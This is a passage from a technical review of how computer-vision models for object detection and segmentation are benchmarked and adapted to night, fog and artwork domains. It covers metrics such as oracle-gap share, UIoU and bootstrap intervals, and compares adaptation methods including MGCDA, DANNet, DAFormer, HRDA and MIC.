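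Outdated oracles also make comparisons misleading. Kondapaneni and colleagues' detector, trained without any labelled watercolours, beats the 2018 oracle on Watercolor2k by almost 14 points. Each new network therefore needs its own source-only model and oracle, trained with the same augmentation and averaging.

### What pretraining has already shown the model

A model that gets no target images under the protocol may still have been pretrained on similar ones. The detector of Kondapaneni and colleagues uses a diffusion model trained on at least 400 million captioned images from the web, which almost certainly include night photographs and watercolours. For such a model, "unseen domain" means only that the last stage of training included no images from that domain.

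With captions that mention no style, the detector scored 72.1 on Watercolor2k. Adding a description of the style raised the score to 72.2, perhaps because the backbone had already learned what watercolours look like. The captions for the test images come from a second model that can identify the style without being told, so the researchers had to delete phrases such as "watercolor painting" for a fair comparison. These scores don't prove that earlier exposure to watercolours caused the high score, since a strong backbone might also do well on a style absent from its training data.

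Pretraining on captioned web images is acceptable for several reasons. Someone who needs a detector for an art archive can use the same pretrained model, and its training on watercolours will help there as much as in the benchmark. Captions also contain no boxes, so the model still has to learn from photographs where objects begin and end. And older detectors start from ImageNet, which isn't required to exclude night scenes, so banning web images would only replace one arbitrary limit with another.

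Researchers test on unseen domains partly to estimate how a model will cope with conditions that nobody foresaw. The main objection to earlier exposure is that a score on a familiar kind of image is weak evidence for that. Exposure also distorts comparisons between methods. If one method uses a model pretrained on ImageNet and another uses one pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, the second may score higher only because of its data.

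The test images may also be in the pretraining collection. The pictures in Watercolor2k and Clipart1k were online before they became benchmarks. The researchers behind Dark Zurich took their own images, so early pretraining collections were less likely to include them, but the dataset has now been public for years.

Pretraining exposure to the test images, or to similar ones, matters a great deal for a claim that a method generalises, but little for choosing a detector to use on watercolours. Anyone making such a claim should also run a source-only model with the same pretrained backbone, to measure what the method adds. They should search the pretraining data for copies of the test images, if the data are public, and test on pictures made after those data were collected. The new pictures can't have been in the pretraining data, but the model may still have seen other night scenes or watercolours.

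### What a paper must state

A score can be compared with another when the paper gives all of the following. If something is missing and the code is public, running the model again is safer than guessing.

- What the model got from the target domain: nothing, words, one image, unlabelled images, tags or full labels. Matched daytime photographs need a separate mention.
- The source dataset and the number of labelled images in it.
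- The exact set of test images, with its size, and whether a server with hidden labels computed the score.
- The metric in full. The detector that scores 72.1 on Watercolor2k at a threshold of 0.5 scores 42.1 on the stricter AP.
- The backbone, the decoder and the number of parameters.
- The image size in training and testing, and any averaging over several sizes.
- How the researchers chose the settings and the checkpoint, and which labels they used to do so.
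- A source-only model and an oracle with the same network, augmentation and weight averaging.
- The pretraining data, and whether they could include the target domain or the test images themselves.
- Which scores the researchers computed themselves and which they copied from other papers.

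## Computing the score, the gap and its uncertainty

Once two results follow the same rules, the next step is to calculate how much accuracy is lost when the domain changes. Different ways of expressing this loss sometimes rank the same models differently. Scores also vary by chance, because a test set is only a sample of night streets or paintings and each training run produces a slightly different model. On small test sets, this variation can exceed the difference between two methods.

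### Ways to state the loss

The usual measures combine four scores. A is the source-only model's score on source images, and B is its score on target images. M is an adapted model's score on the same target images, and O is an oracle's score on them.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A − B |
| Relative drop | (A − B) / A |
| Relative performance under corruption | B / A, with B averaged over many kinds of image damage |
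| Gap to the oracle | O − B |
| Share of the oracle gap recovered | (M − B) / (O − B) |
| Effective robustness | B − β(A), where β(A) is the target score to expect from a model with source score A |

Absolute and relative drops can disagree about which dataset gives a detector more trouble. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, ran Faster R-CNN on the corrupted images of Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C. They averaged its score P over the 15 corruptions c and five strengths s, and divided the result by the score on clean images:

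mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s), and rPC = mPC / P(clean).

The score fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on Pascal VOC and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes. The absolute drop is larger on VOC (31.9 points against 24.2), but the detector kept 60.4% of its score there and only 33.4% on Cityscapes. The ratio is the better guide because a detector that starts at 36.4 has fewer points to lose. The ratios are still not fully comparable, because the VOC scores are AP50 and the Cityscapes scores use the stricter AP.

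The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on COCO with four backbones of increasing strength, and its clean score rose from 36.3 to 41.3. All four versions lost about 18 points under corruption, so the backbone made no difference by absolute drop, but rPC improved from 50.2% to 56.6%. The stronger backbones kept their full lead on corrupted images but did not extend it.

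Effective robustness compares a model's target score with what its source score would lead one to expect. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) defines it as the distance above a line fitted to many ordinary models. For COCO-O, Mao and colleagues fitted the line to 11 classic detectors and found a slope of 0.45, so the expected score on COCO-O is 0.45 times the score on COCO. Three of their detectors compare as follows:

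| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 21.0 | 56% | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 45% | +4.3 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 24.9 | 59% | −1.8 |

The two versions of Faster R-CNN have almost the same absolute drop from COCO to COCO-O. But the version with PVTv2-B2 scores 8.2 points higher on COCO, which should raise its COCO-O score by about 3.7 points, and the actual increase is 8.5.

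A detector can have a high effective robustness and still be useless. One that scored 10 on COCO and 8 on COCO-O would have an effective robustness of 3.5, close to the best in the table. The measure also depends on the line relating source and target scores. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* fits this line after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), because the relation between the raw accuracies is curved. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports linear trends for a range of natural shifts, and some shifts with no such trend. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), wrong training labels combined with irrelevant image features can reverse the trend, so that models with better source scores do worse on the target.

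Anyone who wants to use effective robustness for night or fog should therefore plot a dozen or more models first, especially since clear-weather scores poorly predicted the fog results of Leta and colleagues.

### How much of the oracle gap a method recovers

On Watercolor2k, the source-only detector of Inoue and colleagues scores 49.6 and their oracle 58.4, a gap of 8.8 points. Their main adaptation method reaches 54.3. It recovers

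(54.3 − 49.6) / (58.4 − 49.6) = 4.7 / 8.8, or 53% of the gap.

The same method gains 12.3 points on Comic2k and 19.2 on Clipart1k, or 57% and 67% of the gaps there. Relative to the gap, it works about as well on watercolours as on comics, even though it gains only 4.7 points on watercolours.

With the extra Behance watercolours, the method reaches 59.1 and recovers 9.5 / 8.8, or 108%, of the gap. A share above 100% means the oracle's score is not an upper bound. When the gap is small, the share is also sensitive to errors in the oracle's score. If the oracle had scored one point higher or lower, the 53% would have been 48% or 60%.

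The number of target labels behind an oracle can change the conclusion completely. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted DeepLab-v2 from Cityscapes to all four bad conditions in ACDC with a method called CISS, which raised its mIoU from 38.0 to 47.2. They also trained three oracles:

| Labelled ACDC images | Oracle mIoU | Share recovered by CISS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.1 | 101% |
| 200 | 49.3 | 81% |
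| 1,600 | 55.3 | 53% |

A paper could truthfully report either that CISS closes the whole gap or that it closes half. The 101% figure is still useful to someone with a labelling budget, because it shows that adaptation helped about as much as 100 labelled images, which take some 330 hours to annotate.

An adapted model can outscore even an oracle trained on all 1,600 labels. With a newer network, the adaptation method MIC scored 70.4, compared with 56.8 for the source-only model and 67.8 for the oracle, so it closed 124% of the gap. The oracle was better on pavements (74.2 against 67.1) and sky (96.2 against 87.0), while MIC was better on persons (71.3 against 64.2) and riders (49.4 against 30.6). Sakaridis and colleagues credit the design of the adaptation methods. The source labels probably helped too, since Cityscapes contains far more people than ACDC.

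The share of the gap closed can also be negative. AdaptSegNet lowered DeepLab-v2's score from 38.0 to 33.4, which is −27% of the gap to the full oracle. A paper should report the baseline, adapted and oracle scores beside the percentage, because they can't be recovered from the percentage alone.

### Separating darkness from camera and place

With the labelled clear-day images in the extended ACDC, testers can separate how much of a model's drop in score at night comes from the darkness and how much comes from the new camera and streets. Dark Zurich can't be used for this because the daytime images paired with its test images have no labels.

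DeepLab-v2, trained on Cityscapes, scores 51.7 on ACDC's clear-day images and 30.1 at night. Wu and colleagues measured 65.7 for the same type of network on Cityscapes. Of the total loss of 35.6 points, about 14.0 therefore come with the new camera and streets, and 21.6 with the night. The split is approximate because the 65.7 may belong to a separately trained model and because the day and night images don't all show the same places. Only 125 of the 500 clear-day test images are paired with night images, and the others show places from the fog, rain and snow sets.

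The 21.6 points still mix two effects. Night images are harder for any model, and this particular model has never trained on them. Comparing oracles for day and night separates the two:

| Model | Clear day | Night | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v2 trained on Cityscapes (mIoU) | 51.7 | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| DeepLab-v2 oracles (mIoU) | 62.5 | 45.4 | 17.1 |
| Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes (AP50) | 25.9 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
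| Faster R-CNN oracles (AP50) | 30.9 | 27.9 | 3.0 |

Even when trained with labels for each condition, DeepLab-v2 does 17.1 points worse at night. By this estimate, those points are due to harder images, and only the remaining 4.5 points of its loss are due to training on daytime images. The detector loses just 3.0 points to harder images and 8.5 to not having trained on them. One likely reason is that the detector has to find only people and vehicles, and vehicles have lights, while DeepLab-v2's mIoU also counts sky, vegetation and terrain, which turn black at night.

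Both night oracles had 400 training images, while the clear-day oracles had 800, so the table probably overstates how hard night is in itself. But adding images from the other three bad conditions did not help DeepLab-v2, which scored 45.3 at night when trained on all 1,600 images from the four conditions.

Daytime images can also show what an adaptation method has learned. Sakaridis and colleagues used a method called MRNet to adapt DeepLab-v2 to unlabelled clear-day images from ACDC. The network's score on such images rose from 51.7 to 62.2, almost level with the oracle, so MRNet had nearly closed the gap that the camera and streets cause. When they used MRNet to adapt the network to the four bad conditions, its score on them fell from 38.0 to 36.1.

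A method can therefore adapt a model to a new camera without helping it handle darkness. If the model were tested only on night images, the resulting rise in its score would look like progress on darkness. Testing the adapted model on the paired daytime images as well guards against this mistake. If its score rises as much by day as by night, the method has probably adapted it to the camera.

### Credit for leaving a pixel unlabelled

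The ordinary IoU penalises every wrong label equally, even in a region too dark for a person to identify. For a car, a wrong label there is worse than no label, because the driving software can slow the car down if the model marks the region as unreadable. Sakaridis and colleagues designed the uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU) to reward a model for withholding a label in such regions.

The model abstains wherever its confidence in its best class is below a threshold θ. With 19 classes, that confidence can't be lower than 1/19, so a threshold of 1/19 produces no abstentions. For each class, the metric then needs five pixel counts:

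- True positives (TP) belong to the class, and the model labels them correctly.
- False positives (FP) belong to another class, but the model gives them this one.
- False negatives (FN) belong to the class, but the model gives them another one.
- True invalids (TI) belong to the class and lie in an invalid region, and the model abstains.
- False invalids (FI) belong to the class and are recognisable, but the model abstains.

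The score for the class is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

TP, TI, FN and FI together make up all the labelled pixels of the class, so the denominator is the true area of the class plus the false positives. Without abstentions, TI and FI are zero and the formula becomes the ordinary IoU.

Suppose a dark hedge covers 100 pixels. The model labels 60 of them correctly and 40 as something else, and it also labels 20 pixels of the wall behind as hedge. Its IoU is 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 60/120 = 0.50. Now the tester raises the threshold. The model abstains on 30 of the 40 mislabelled pixels, all of them unrecognisable to a person, and also gives up 5 recognisable pixels that it had labelled correctly. This leaves TP = 55, TI = 30, FP = 20, FN = 10 and FI = 5, and

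UIoU = (55 + 30) / (55 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 5) = 85/120 = 0.71.

In this example the model gained 30 pixels and lost 5. Abstaining on a recognisable pixel that it had already mislabelled would lose nothing, because the pixel would only move from FN to FI. It would also remove a false positive from the class the model had wrongly chosen.

Sakaridis and colleagues prove that abstaining at some confidence threshold gives a class a higher UIoU than its IoU if two conditions hold. First, there must be two confidence levels, θ1 < θ2, such that the model's confidence is at most θ1 on every invalid pixel and at least θ2 on every recognisable one. Second, the model must make at least one error involving the class on an invalid pixel.

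The proof uses a threshold between θ1 and θ2, which makes the model abstain on all invalid pixels and no others. FI is then zero, and correct labels on invalid pixels turn from TP into TI, which leaves the score unchanged. Each false negative on an invalid pixel becomes a TI and raises the numerator, and each false positive there is removed from the denominator.

A single overconfident label on a black pixel violates this assumption. This can easily happen in night images, where a network may confidently label black sky as building. When confidences overlap, abstaining may still help, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In practice, the tester has to compute the UIoU over a range of thresholds and choose one using validation images. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues use an average version of the metric, which rewards low confidence on invalid pixels and high confidence on the rest.

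UIoU scores also need their own baseline. A model that abstains on the entire image gets a UIoU for each class equal to the share of that class's pixels that are invalid. In Dark Zurich, that share is about a quarter overall. If it were the same in every class, the model would have a mean UIoU of about 25, not far below the day-trained RefineNet's mIoU of 28.5. Papers should therefore never compare one model's UIoU with another model's IoU, and should report the ordinary mIoU alongside any UIoU.

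### One truck, one bicycle

mIoU and mAP weight all classes equally, so a rare class can decide a comparison. On the Dark Zurich test set, MGCDA has an mIoU of 42.5 and its predecessor GCMA has 42.0. MGCDA raised the IoU for trucks from 39.2 to 66.0, a gain of 26.8 points that adds 1.4 points to the mean over 19 classes. Without trucks, GCMA would lead 42.1 to 41.2. MGCDA is ahead in only seven classes and behind in eleven, and both methods score zero on buses.

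A few vehicles may have decided the ranking on this test set. MGCDA's gain on sky, from 32.1 to 55.8, is more trustworthy because sky appears in most street images. Its leads of 3.8 points on Nighttime Driving and 1.7 on BDD100K-night are also better evidence than the half-point gap here.

Watercolor2k has the same problem with bicycles, because its test half has about 14 of them. Detecting one more bicycle raises recall for the class by 1/14, or 7 points. If precision stays high, AP rises by about as much, and the mAP over six classes rises by 1.2 points. That is more than the 0.7 points by which the best method of Inoue and colleagues beats their oracle.

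Bicycles account for that lead. On them, the method has an AP of 86.3 and the oracle only 76.0, which is below even the source-only detector's 79.8. Over the other five classes, the oracle has the higher mean AP, 55.0 to 53.7, and the share of the gap recovered is 89%, down from 108% over all six.

The standard error of recall gives a rough estimate of the chance error for a class. If a detector finds a fraction p of n independent objects, its recall is p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 14 bicycles and p = 0.8, this is 0.11, or 11 points, which adds 1.8 points of uncertainty to the mAP. For the roughly 1,240 people in the test half and p = 0.65, it is 1.4 points, which adds 0.2 points. These figures only indicate the scale, because AP is not the same as recall and objects in one picture are not independent.

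### Bootstrap intervals

A better estimate comes from the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the one at hand. For a segmentation model and 151 labelled images, it works like this:

1. For each image, save a table of 19 × 19 pixel counts, with the true classes in rows and the predicted classes in columns.
2. Draw 151 images at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
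3. Add up their tables and calculate the mIoU from the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and sort the results. The range from about the 25th to the 975th value is a 95% interval.

To compare two models, the tester uses the same draws for both and records the difference in mIoU for each draw. Both models usually do poorly on the same images, so the difference varies less than either score. If one model leads by 0.5 points and the interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 2.6, the tester can't tell from this test set which model is better.

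For a detector, the program must repeat the whole AP calculation on every draw. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that mAP does not break down into separate terms for each image, because it depends on how all the boxes rank together. The program therefore merges the boxes from the drawn images, sorts them again by confidence and computes a new precision-recall curve. Averaging AP values from single images would give a different quantity.

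Ordinary resampling treats the images as independent, which makes the interval too narrow when neighbouring images show the same street. Resampling whole stretches of the route instead of single images reduces this error. The correction could be large on Dark Zurich because all its test images come from one lap.

A bootstrap draw can miss a rare class. If the class appears in k of the n images, this happens with probability (1 − k/n)^n, which is close to e^(−k). For a test set of 151 images, a class in three images is missing from 5% of draws, and a class in a single image from 37%. Its IoU may then be undefined, so the tester must decide beforehand whether to leave the class out of the mean for those draws. Resampling also cannot show how a model would handle variants of a class that the test set lacks, such as other kinds of bus. For a rare class, reporting the number of objects is more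 honest than reporting an interval.

If a server hides the test labels, outsiders can't build the tables for each image. They can still run the bootstrap on the validation images, and ACDC has 106 of these taken at night.

### Repeated training runs

The bootstrap keeps the trained model fixed, but training is random too. The training program shuffles the images, crops them at random and often starts the new layers with random weights. A number called the seed determines these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different model.

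Suppose three runs of one method score 42.1, 43.0 and 41.5. Their mean is 42.2 and their standard deviation s is 0.75. If a rival method has the same standard deviation and each method has k runs, the standard error of the difference between their means is s√(2/k). With three runs each, this is 0.62, so a lead of 0.5 points is less than one standard error. Each method would need about 18 runs for 0.5 points to equal two standard errors.

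Few groups have the resources for 18 runs of a large network, but three to five are enough to show whether a method's results vary widely between runs. The paper should report the mean and the spread instead of the best run. The source-only model and the oracle also need repeated runs, because random variation in their scores also affects the share of the gap recovered.

Varying the seed and resampling the test set measure different errors, so a small spread between seeds doesn't make up for a small test set. Ten runs on Watercolor2k are all scored on the same 14 or so bicycles. A careful comparison includes both measures, but neither covers the error from filming in only one city.

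### Night with labels

Some differences are too large and too consistent to be noise. Night is the hardest of ACDC's four conditions for segmentation even when a network has trained on its labels. Sakaridis and colleagues and Leta and colleagues report these mIoU scores on the test set for networks trained on labelled images from all four conditions:

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
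| DeepLab-v2 | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| LiDSeg with PIDNet (2026) | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 |

Each network scores 8 to 9 points lower at night than in its next-worst condition. Random variation in training can't explain this gap, but the choice of test images might, because all four networks are tested on the same 500 night images, which might show unusually difficult places.

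Leta and colleagues add, from their own training, that night scenes have little fine detail for LiDSeg to reconstruct, so fog, rain and snow affect what the network learns more than night does. Training on the other conditions still improved night scores on the validation images by up to 12 points compared with training on night alone.

A score of about 65 is therefore a more realistic reference for a night segmentation model than the 81.2 that HRNet reaches on Cityscapes after training on both datasets. The 65 applies to these networks and this amount of labelled data, and a stronger backbone could raise it.

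Trucks, a rare class, enlarge the night deficit here too. A DeepLabv3+ trained only on night images has an mIoU of 59.2 and an IoU of 8.3 for trucks. The versions trained and tested in fog, rain and snow score between 61.7 and 69.3 on trucks. If the night version had reached 61.7 on trucks, its mIoU would be 62.0, still well below the fog version's 68.7.

The rest of the deficit comes mainly from scenery and signs. Vegetation scores 76.1 at night and at least 87.7 in the other conditions, while traffic signs score 54.4 at night and at least 71.7 elsewhere. On persons, however, the night version scores higher than the fog version, 67.4 to 53.5, perhaps because fog hides distant people, who appear small. Detectors, which detect only people and vehicles, show hardly any difference between night and fog when trained with labels. The Faster R-CNN oracles reach an AP50 of 27.9 at night and 28.9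 in fog, and the oracles for FCOS, a one-stage detector, reach 28.7 and 28.6.

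## Adapting a model with unlabelled target images

Annotators need more than three hours to label one night image, but a car with a camera can collect thousands of unlabelled ones in an evening. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses these unlabelled images. Each method needs a substitute for labels to teach the model what the images show, and the method's typical failures result from the substitute it uses.

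### Repainting labelled images

The simplest approach is to make labelled daytime images look like night and train on them with their original labels. CycleGAN, a widely used image translation program, learns to do this from two separate collections of images, without pairs of the same scene. One of its networks turns day into night and another turns night into day. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish real images from translated ones, and the translators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. A convincing night image could still show a different street, so CycleGAN also requires that an image translated to night and back closely match the original.

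Sakaridis and colleagues translated the Cityscapes training images into the style of Dark Zurich's night images and trained the day-trained RefineNet further on them. This raised its mIoU on the Dark Zurich test set from 28.5 to 40.2, whereas translating the test images from night to day had lowered it to 7.2. A likely reason is that a strange patch in a test image leads directly to wrong labels but has little effect in one training image among thousands.

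How CycleGAN is trained changes RefineNet's score by about three points. CycleGAN normally trains on crops of 256 × 256 pixels, which are too small to show that a night street has a dark sky above and a lit road below. RefineNet reached only 37.1 with images from a CycleGAN trained this way. Sakaridis and colleagues got the 40.2 by training CycleGAN on whole images, shrunk to 360 × 720 pixels.

Repainting fails when the resulting image no longer matches the original labels. For example, if most night images have lit windows in their upper half, CycleGAN may paint windows into the sky, and the segmentation network then learns to label windows as sky. Wu and colleagues point out that a translated image is unlikely to keep exactly the same content when the two domains are very different.

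### From day through twilight to night

MGCDA, short for Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation, combines repainted images with real unlabelled ones. A curriculum is a training order that runs from easy to hard, in this case from light to dark. Sakaridis and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train RefineNet on the labelled Cityscapes images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled daytime images of Zurich. Train it further on these images and on Cityscapes images repainted as twilight.
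3. Use the resulting twilight model to label the real twilight images, and correct these labels with daytime photographs of the same places. Train further on the corrected images and on Cityscapes images repainted as night.

A label that a model produces this way is called a pseudo-label. In MGCDA, each model labels only images of a kind it has already adapted to. The segmentation network never trains on real night images, because they are used only to train CycleGAN.

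The correction in step 3 has to account for the fact that the two photographs in a pair were not taken from exactly the same spot. The program estimates how far away each point in the daytime photograph is and how the camera moved between the two shots, then calculates where each point should appear in the twilight image. This needs enough matching points, and 1,852 of the 2,920 pairs had too few. For those pairs, MGCDA uses the method of its predecessor GCMA, a filter that spreads the daytime labels over nearby pixels of similar colour.

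The program then mixes the two predictions at each pixel according to their confidence:

S = (F_t · S_t + α · F_d · S_d) / (F_t + α · F_d).

Here S_t and S_d are the class probabilities from the twilight image and the shifted daytime photograph, F_t and F_d are the highest probability in each, and α is normally 0.6. Suppose the twilight prediction for a dark patch is 0.40 for building and 0.35 for sky, and the daytime prediction is 0.05 for building and 0.90 for sky. The mixed probability is (0.40 × 0.35 + 0.54 × 0.90) / 0.94 = 0.67 for sky and 0.20 for building, so the label changes to sky. If one prediction is a movable object such as a car and the other gives that class a probability of 0.2 or less, α drops to 0.3, because the car has probably driven away.

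Sakaridis and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the Dark Zurich test set:

| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| RefineNet, source-only | 28.5 |
| Straight to night | 33.6 |
| Twilight images added, in mixed order | 34.0 |
| Day, twilight and night in order | 38.2 |
| The same, with labels corrected by the filter | 40.3 |
| The same, with labels corrected by shifting (MGCDA) | 42.5 |

Twilight images added 0.4 points in mixed order and 4.6 in the right order. But repainted images alone gave a score of 40.2, so the real images did not help until the daytime photographs had corrected their pseudo-labels. Even then the advantage was only 2.3 points. Some of that may be chance, since GCMA with the filter scored higher with the weaker repainted images (42.0) than with what appear to be the better ones (40.3 in the table).

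MGCDA needs someone to drive the same route by day, at twilight and at night. It also did worse than the source-only model on some classes, and the IoU for walls fell from 20.8 to 7.8. If a car has already photographed a route by day, the correction can also run while the car drives that route at night, which raised the score to 44.1.

### Adversarial alignment

A discriminator can also work on a segmentation network's output. In AdaptSegNet, a method from 2018, the discriminator receives a map of predicted classes and learns to classify it as coming from a Cityscapes image or a night image. The segmentation network learns to make its night maps indistinguishable from its daytime maps. The method needs neither pseudo-labels nor pairs of images.

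AdaptSegNet raised the mIoU of DeepLab-v2 on the Dark Zurich night test set only from 28.8 to 30.4. The IoU for pavements rose from 21.8 to 44.2, but sky fell from 18.0 to 1.2 and traffic lights from 20.2 to 5.6. Two related methods, ADVENT and BDL, reached mIoUs of 29.7 and 30.8 and also recognised almost no sky. The discriminator checks only whether a segmentation map looks like a daytime map, without comparing it with the image. A map with buildings up to the top edge passes easily because many Cityscapes streets are narrow and show little sky.

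DANNet adds information about the individual image. At each training step, Wu and colleagues feed it a labelled Cityscapes image, a daytime image from Zurich and the night image from the same place. A small relighting network first brings the three to a similar brightness. The segmentation network then labels them, and its daytime prediction serves as a pseudo-label for the night image, but only for things that stay in place, such as roads, poles and sky. To allow for small shifts between the two views, the program accepts a match anywhere within a 3 × 3 block of pixels. Two discriminators compare the Zurich maps with the Cityscapes maps. The total loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

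L = 0.01 · L_light + L_seg + L_static + 0.01 · L_adv,

where L_seg measures errors on the labelled images, L_static disagreement with the daytime pseudo-labels, L_light the relighting and L_adv the discriminators.

DANNet's performance depends mainly on its daytime pseudo-labels, although Wu and colleagues present it as an adversarial method. Without L_static, the loss that uses these labels, its mIoU on the validation images fell from 36.8 to 20.5, about the same as AdaptSegNet's 20.2. Removing the relighting network and its loss lowered mIoU by only 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues did not test DANNet without the discriminators, so the discriminators' contribution is unknown.

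Because these pseudo-labels leave out everything that moves, DANNet is good at scenery and weaker on road users. On the Dark Zurich test images, its IoU for sky is 80.2 and MGCDA's is 55.8, but MGCDA does better on persons (52.1 to 45.7) and cars (74.7 to 67.4). DANNet has the higher mIoU on these images, 45.2 to 42.5. On Nighttime Driving, MGCDA has the higher mIoU, 49.4 to 47.7, perhaps because only two of the 50 images in that set have labelled sky. MGCDA could be the better choice for avoiding pedestrians, despite its lower mIoU on Dark Zurich.

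Domain-adaptive Faster R-CNN applies the same idea to detection. One discriminator receives the backbone's features for the whole image, which reflect conditions such as fog or darkness, and another receives the features of each proposal, which reflect the appearance of single objects. Training reverses the sign of the discriminators' gradients before they reach the backbone, so the backbone learns to make the domains harder to separate while the discriminators learn to separate them. An extra loss term penalises disagreement between the two discriminators.

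Matching features overall doesn't guarantee that the features of cars in fog match those of cars in clear air. If the foggy images contain fewer cars, the backbone can make the two sets look alike by giving some foggy background the features of cars. This may be one reason the method scored below an unadapted detector in ACDC's real fog. Alignment also did little for art when Inoue and colleagues applied ADDA, an adversarial method designed for classification, to SSD300. The mAP rose from 26.8 to 27.4 on clip art and from 49.6 to 49.8 on watercolours, but fell from 24.9 to 23.8 on comics. They suggest that full alignment is difficult in detection because the features must also preserve where each object is.

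### A teacher and a student

Most current methods rely on self-training, in which a model learns from its own pseudo-labels. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023), in *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies*, describe the loop behind DAFormer, a method from 2022. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that trains and a teacher that supplies labels. One round works like this:

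1. The student trains on a labelled Cityscapes image.
2. The teacher labels an unaltered target image.
3. The program changes the target image's colours, blurs it and mixes in regions cut from another image, together with their labels.
4. The student trains to predict the correct labels for the altered image.
5. The program updates the teacher, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the student's with α = 0.999.

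The teacher works on the easier version of the image, so its labels are usually better than the student's own would be.

Pseudo-labels are often wrong early in training, so the program reduces their influence. It calculates the share of pixels where the teacher's confidence is above a threshold, usually 0.968. If 45% of the pixels pass, each pseudo-label counts 0.45 times as much as a true label. This weight applies to the whole image, so a wrong label in an otherwise easy image counts as much as the correct labels around it.

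DAFormer also shows the network images with rare classes more often, keeps its features for objects close to those learned from ImageNet, and starts with a low learning rate. Its backbone is a Transformer, which computes each part of an image's features by comparing it with other parts, instead of using the fixed filters of a CNN. In a test that adapts from video-game images to Cityscapes, replacing DeepLab-v2 with DAFormer's network raised the score from 56.0 to 68.3 under the same training.

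The loop can still fail on a hard target. Wang and colleagues list DAFormer at 55.3 on the ACDC test set. A similar SegFormer-based network scored 56.8 there without any adaptation, though it may have used a higher resolution. DAFormer's IoU is only 45.8 for sky and 56.9 for road, compared with 71.9 for road from the much older source-only DeepLab-v2.

### Resolution, masking and pairs of images

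HRDA extends the same loop with two views of each image. A large crop at low resolution shows the layout of the street, and a small crop at high resolution, taken from inside the large one, shows details such as distant poles. Another part of the network learns which of the two predictions to favour in each region. Hoyer and colleagues argue that low resolution can even help with large surfaces, because it hides the fine texture of a pavement, which differs between domains. Using a small crop for the details also saves memory.

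On the ACDC test set, HRDA scored 68.0, which is 12.7 points more than DAFormer. Traffic lights improved from 44.8 to 62.9, as expected from a higher resolution, but the largest gains were on road (56.9 to 88.3) and sky (45.8 to 85.9).

*MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) trains the network to use an object's surroundings. It divides each target image into patches of 64 × 64 pixels and hides 70% of them at random. The teacher labels the whole image, and the student has to predict those labels, including the ones for hidden patches, from the remaining patches. To label the hidden patches, the student has to learn, for example, that the surface behind a kerb is usually pavement. For night images, *MIC* leaves out the usual colour changes because they can destroy what little contrast there is.

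Adding masking to HRDA raised the mIoU from 55.9 to 60.2 on the Dark Zurich test set and from 68.0 to 70.4 on ACDC. The IoU for pavements on ACDC rose from 57.9 to 67.1. Masking can't correct a teacher that is wrong about the whole scene, because the student also learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

Refign gets help from outside the loop. For each image in bad conditions, it takes a clear image of the same place, aligns the two pixel by pixel and uses the prediction for the clear image to improve the teacher's labels. Wang and colleagues list the scores on the ACDC test set:

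| | DAFormer | DAFormer with Refign | HRDA | HRDA with Refign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 56.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| Sky | 45.8 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| Person | 57.1 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| **mIoU** | **55.3** | **65.5** | **68.0** | **72.1** |

The clear images almost eliminated DAFormer's errors on sky, so they probably came from bad pseudo-labels rather than a lack of information in the images. As with DANNet, the pairs help less with people, who are rarely in the same place in both images.

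The Dark Zurich test set, where published scores exist, gives a short history of the field:

| Method | Year | Source of information about the target images | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, source-only | – | None | 28.5 |
| AdaptSegNet | 2018 | Discriminator | 30.4 |
| GCMA | 2019 | Repainting, twilight, daytime photographs | 42.0 |
| MGCDA | 2020 | The same, with better alignment | 42.5 |
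| DANNet | 2021 | Daytime photographs, discriminators | 45.2 |
| HRDA | 2022 | Teacher's labels at two resolutions | 55.9 |
| MIC with HRDA | 2022 | The same, with masking | 60.2 |

HRDA scores 10.7 points higher than DANNet, but it also uses a Transformer instead of a CNN, so only part of the gain is due to better adaptation. MIC's gain over HRDA is easier to interpret because both use the same network. DAFormer isn't in the table because Wang and colleagues give only its validation score, 37.1.

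### Intra-class mixing in 2026

Even with better backbones, networks still confuse surfaces that look alike in bad weather, such as a snow-covered pavement and the snow-covered grass beside it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, address this with intra-class mixing. Their program divides an image into an 8 × 8 grid and finds the patches that mostly show one class, such as road. For each pixel, it calculates the difference between the teacher's two highest class probabilities. A smaller difference means a less certain prediction. The program then copies pixels from the more certain half of the road patches over the less certain half, but only where both pixels are labelled "road". The student must give the mixed image the same labels as the original, which teaches it that road can look different from place to place.

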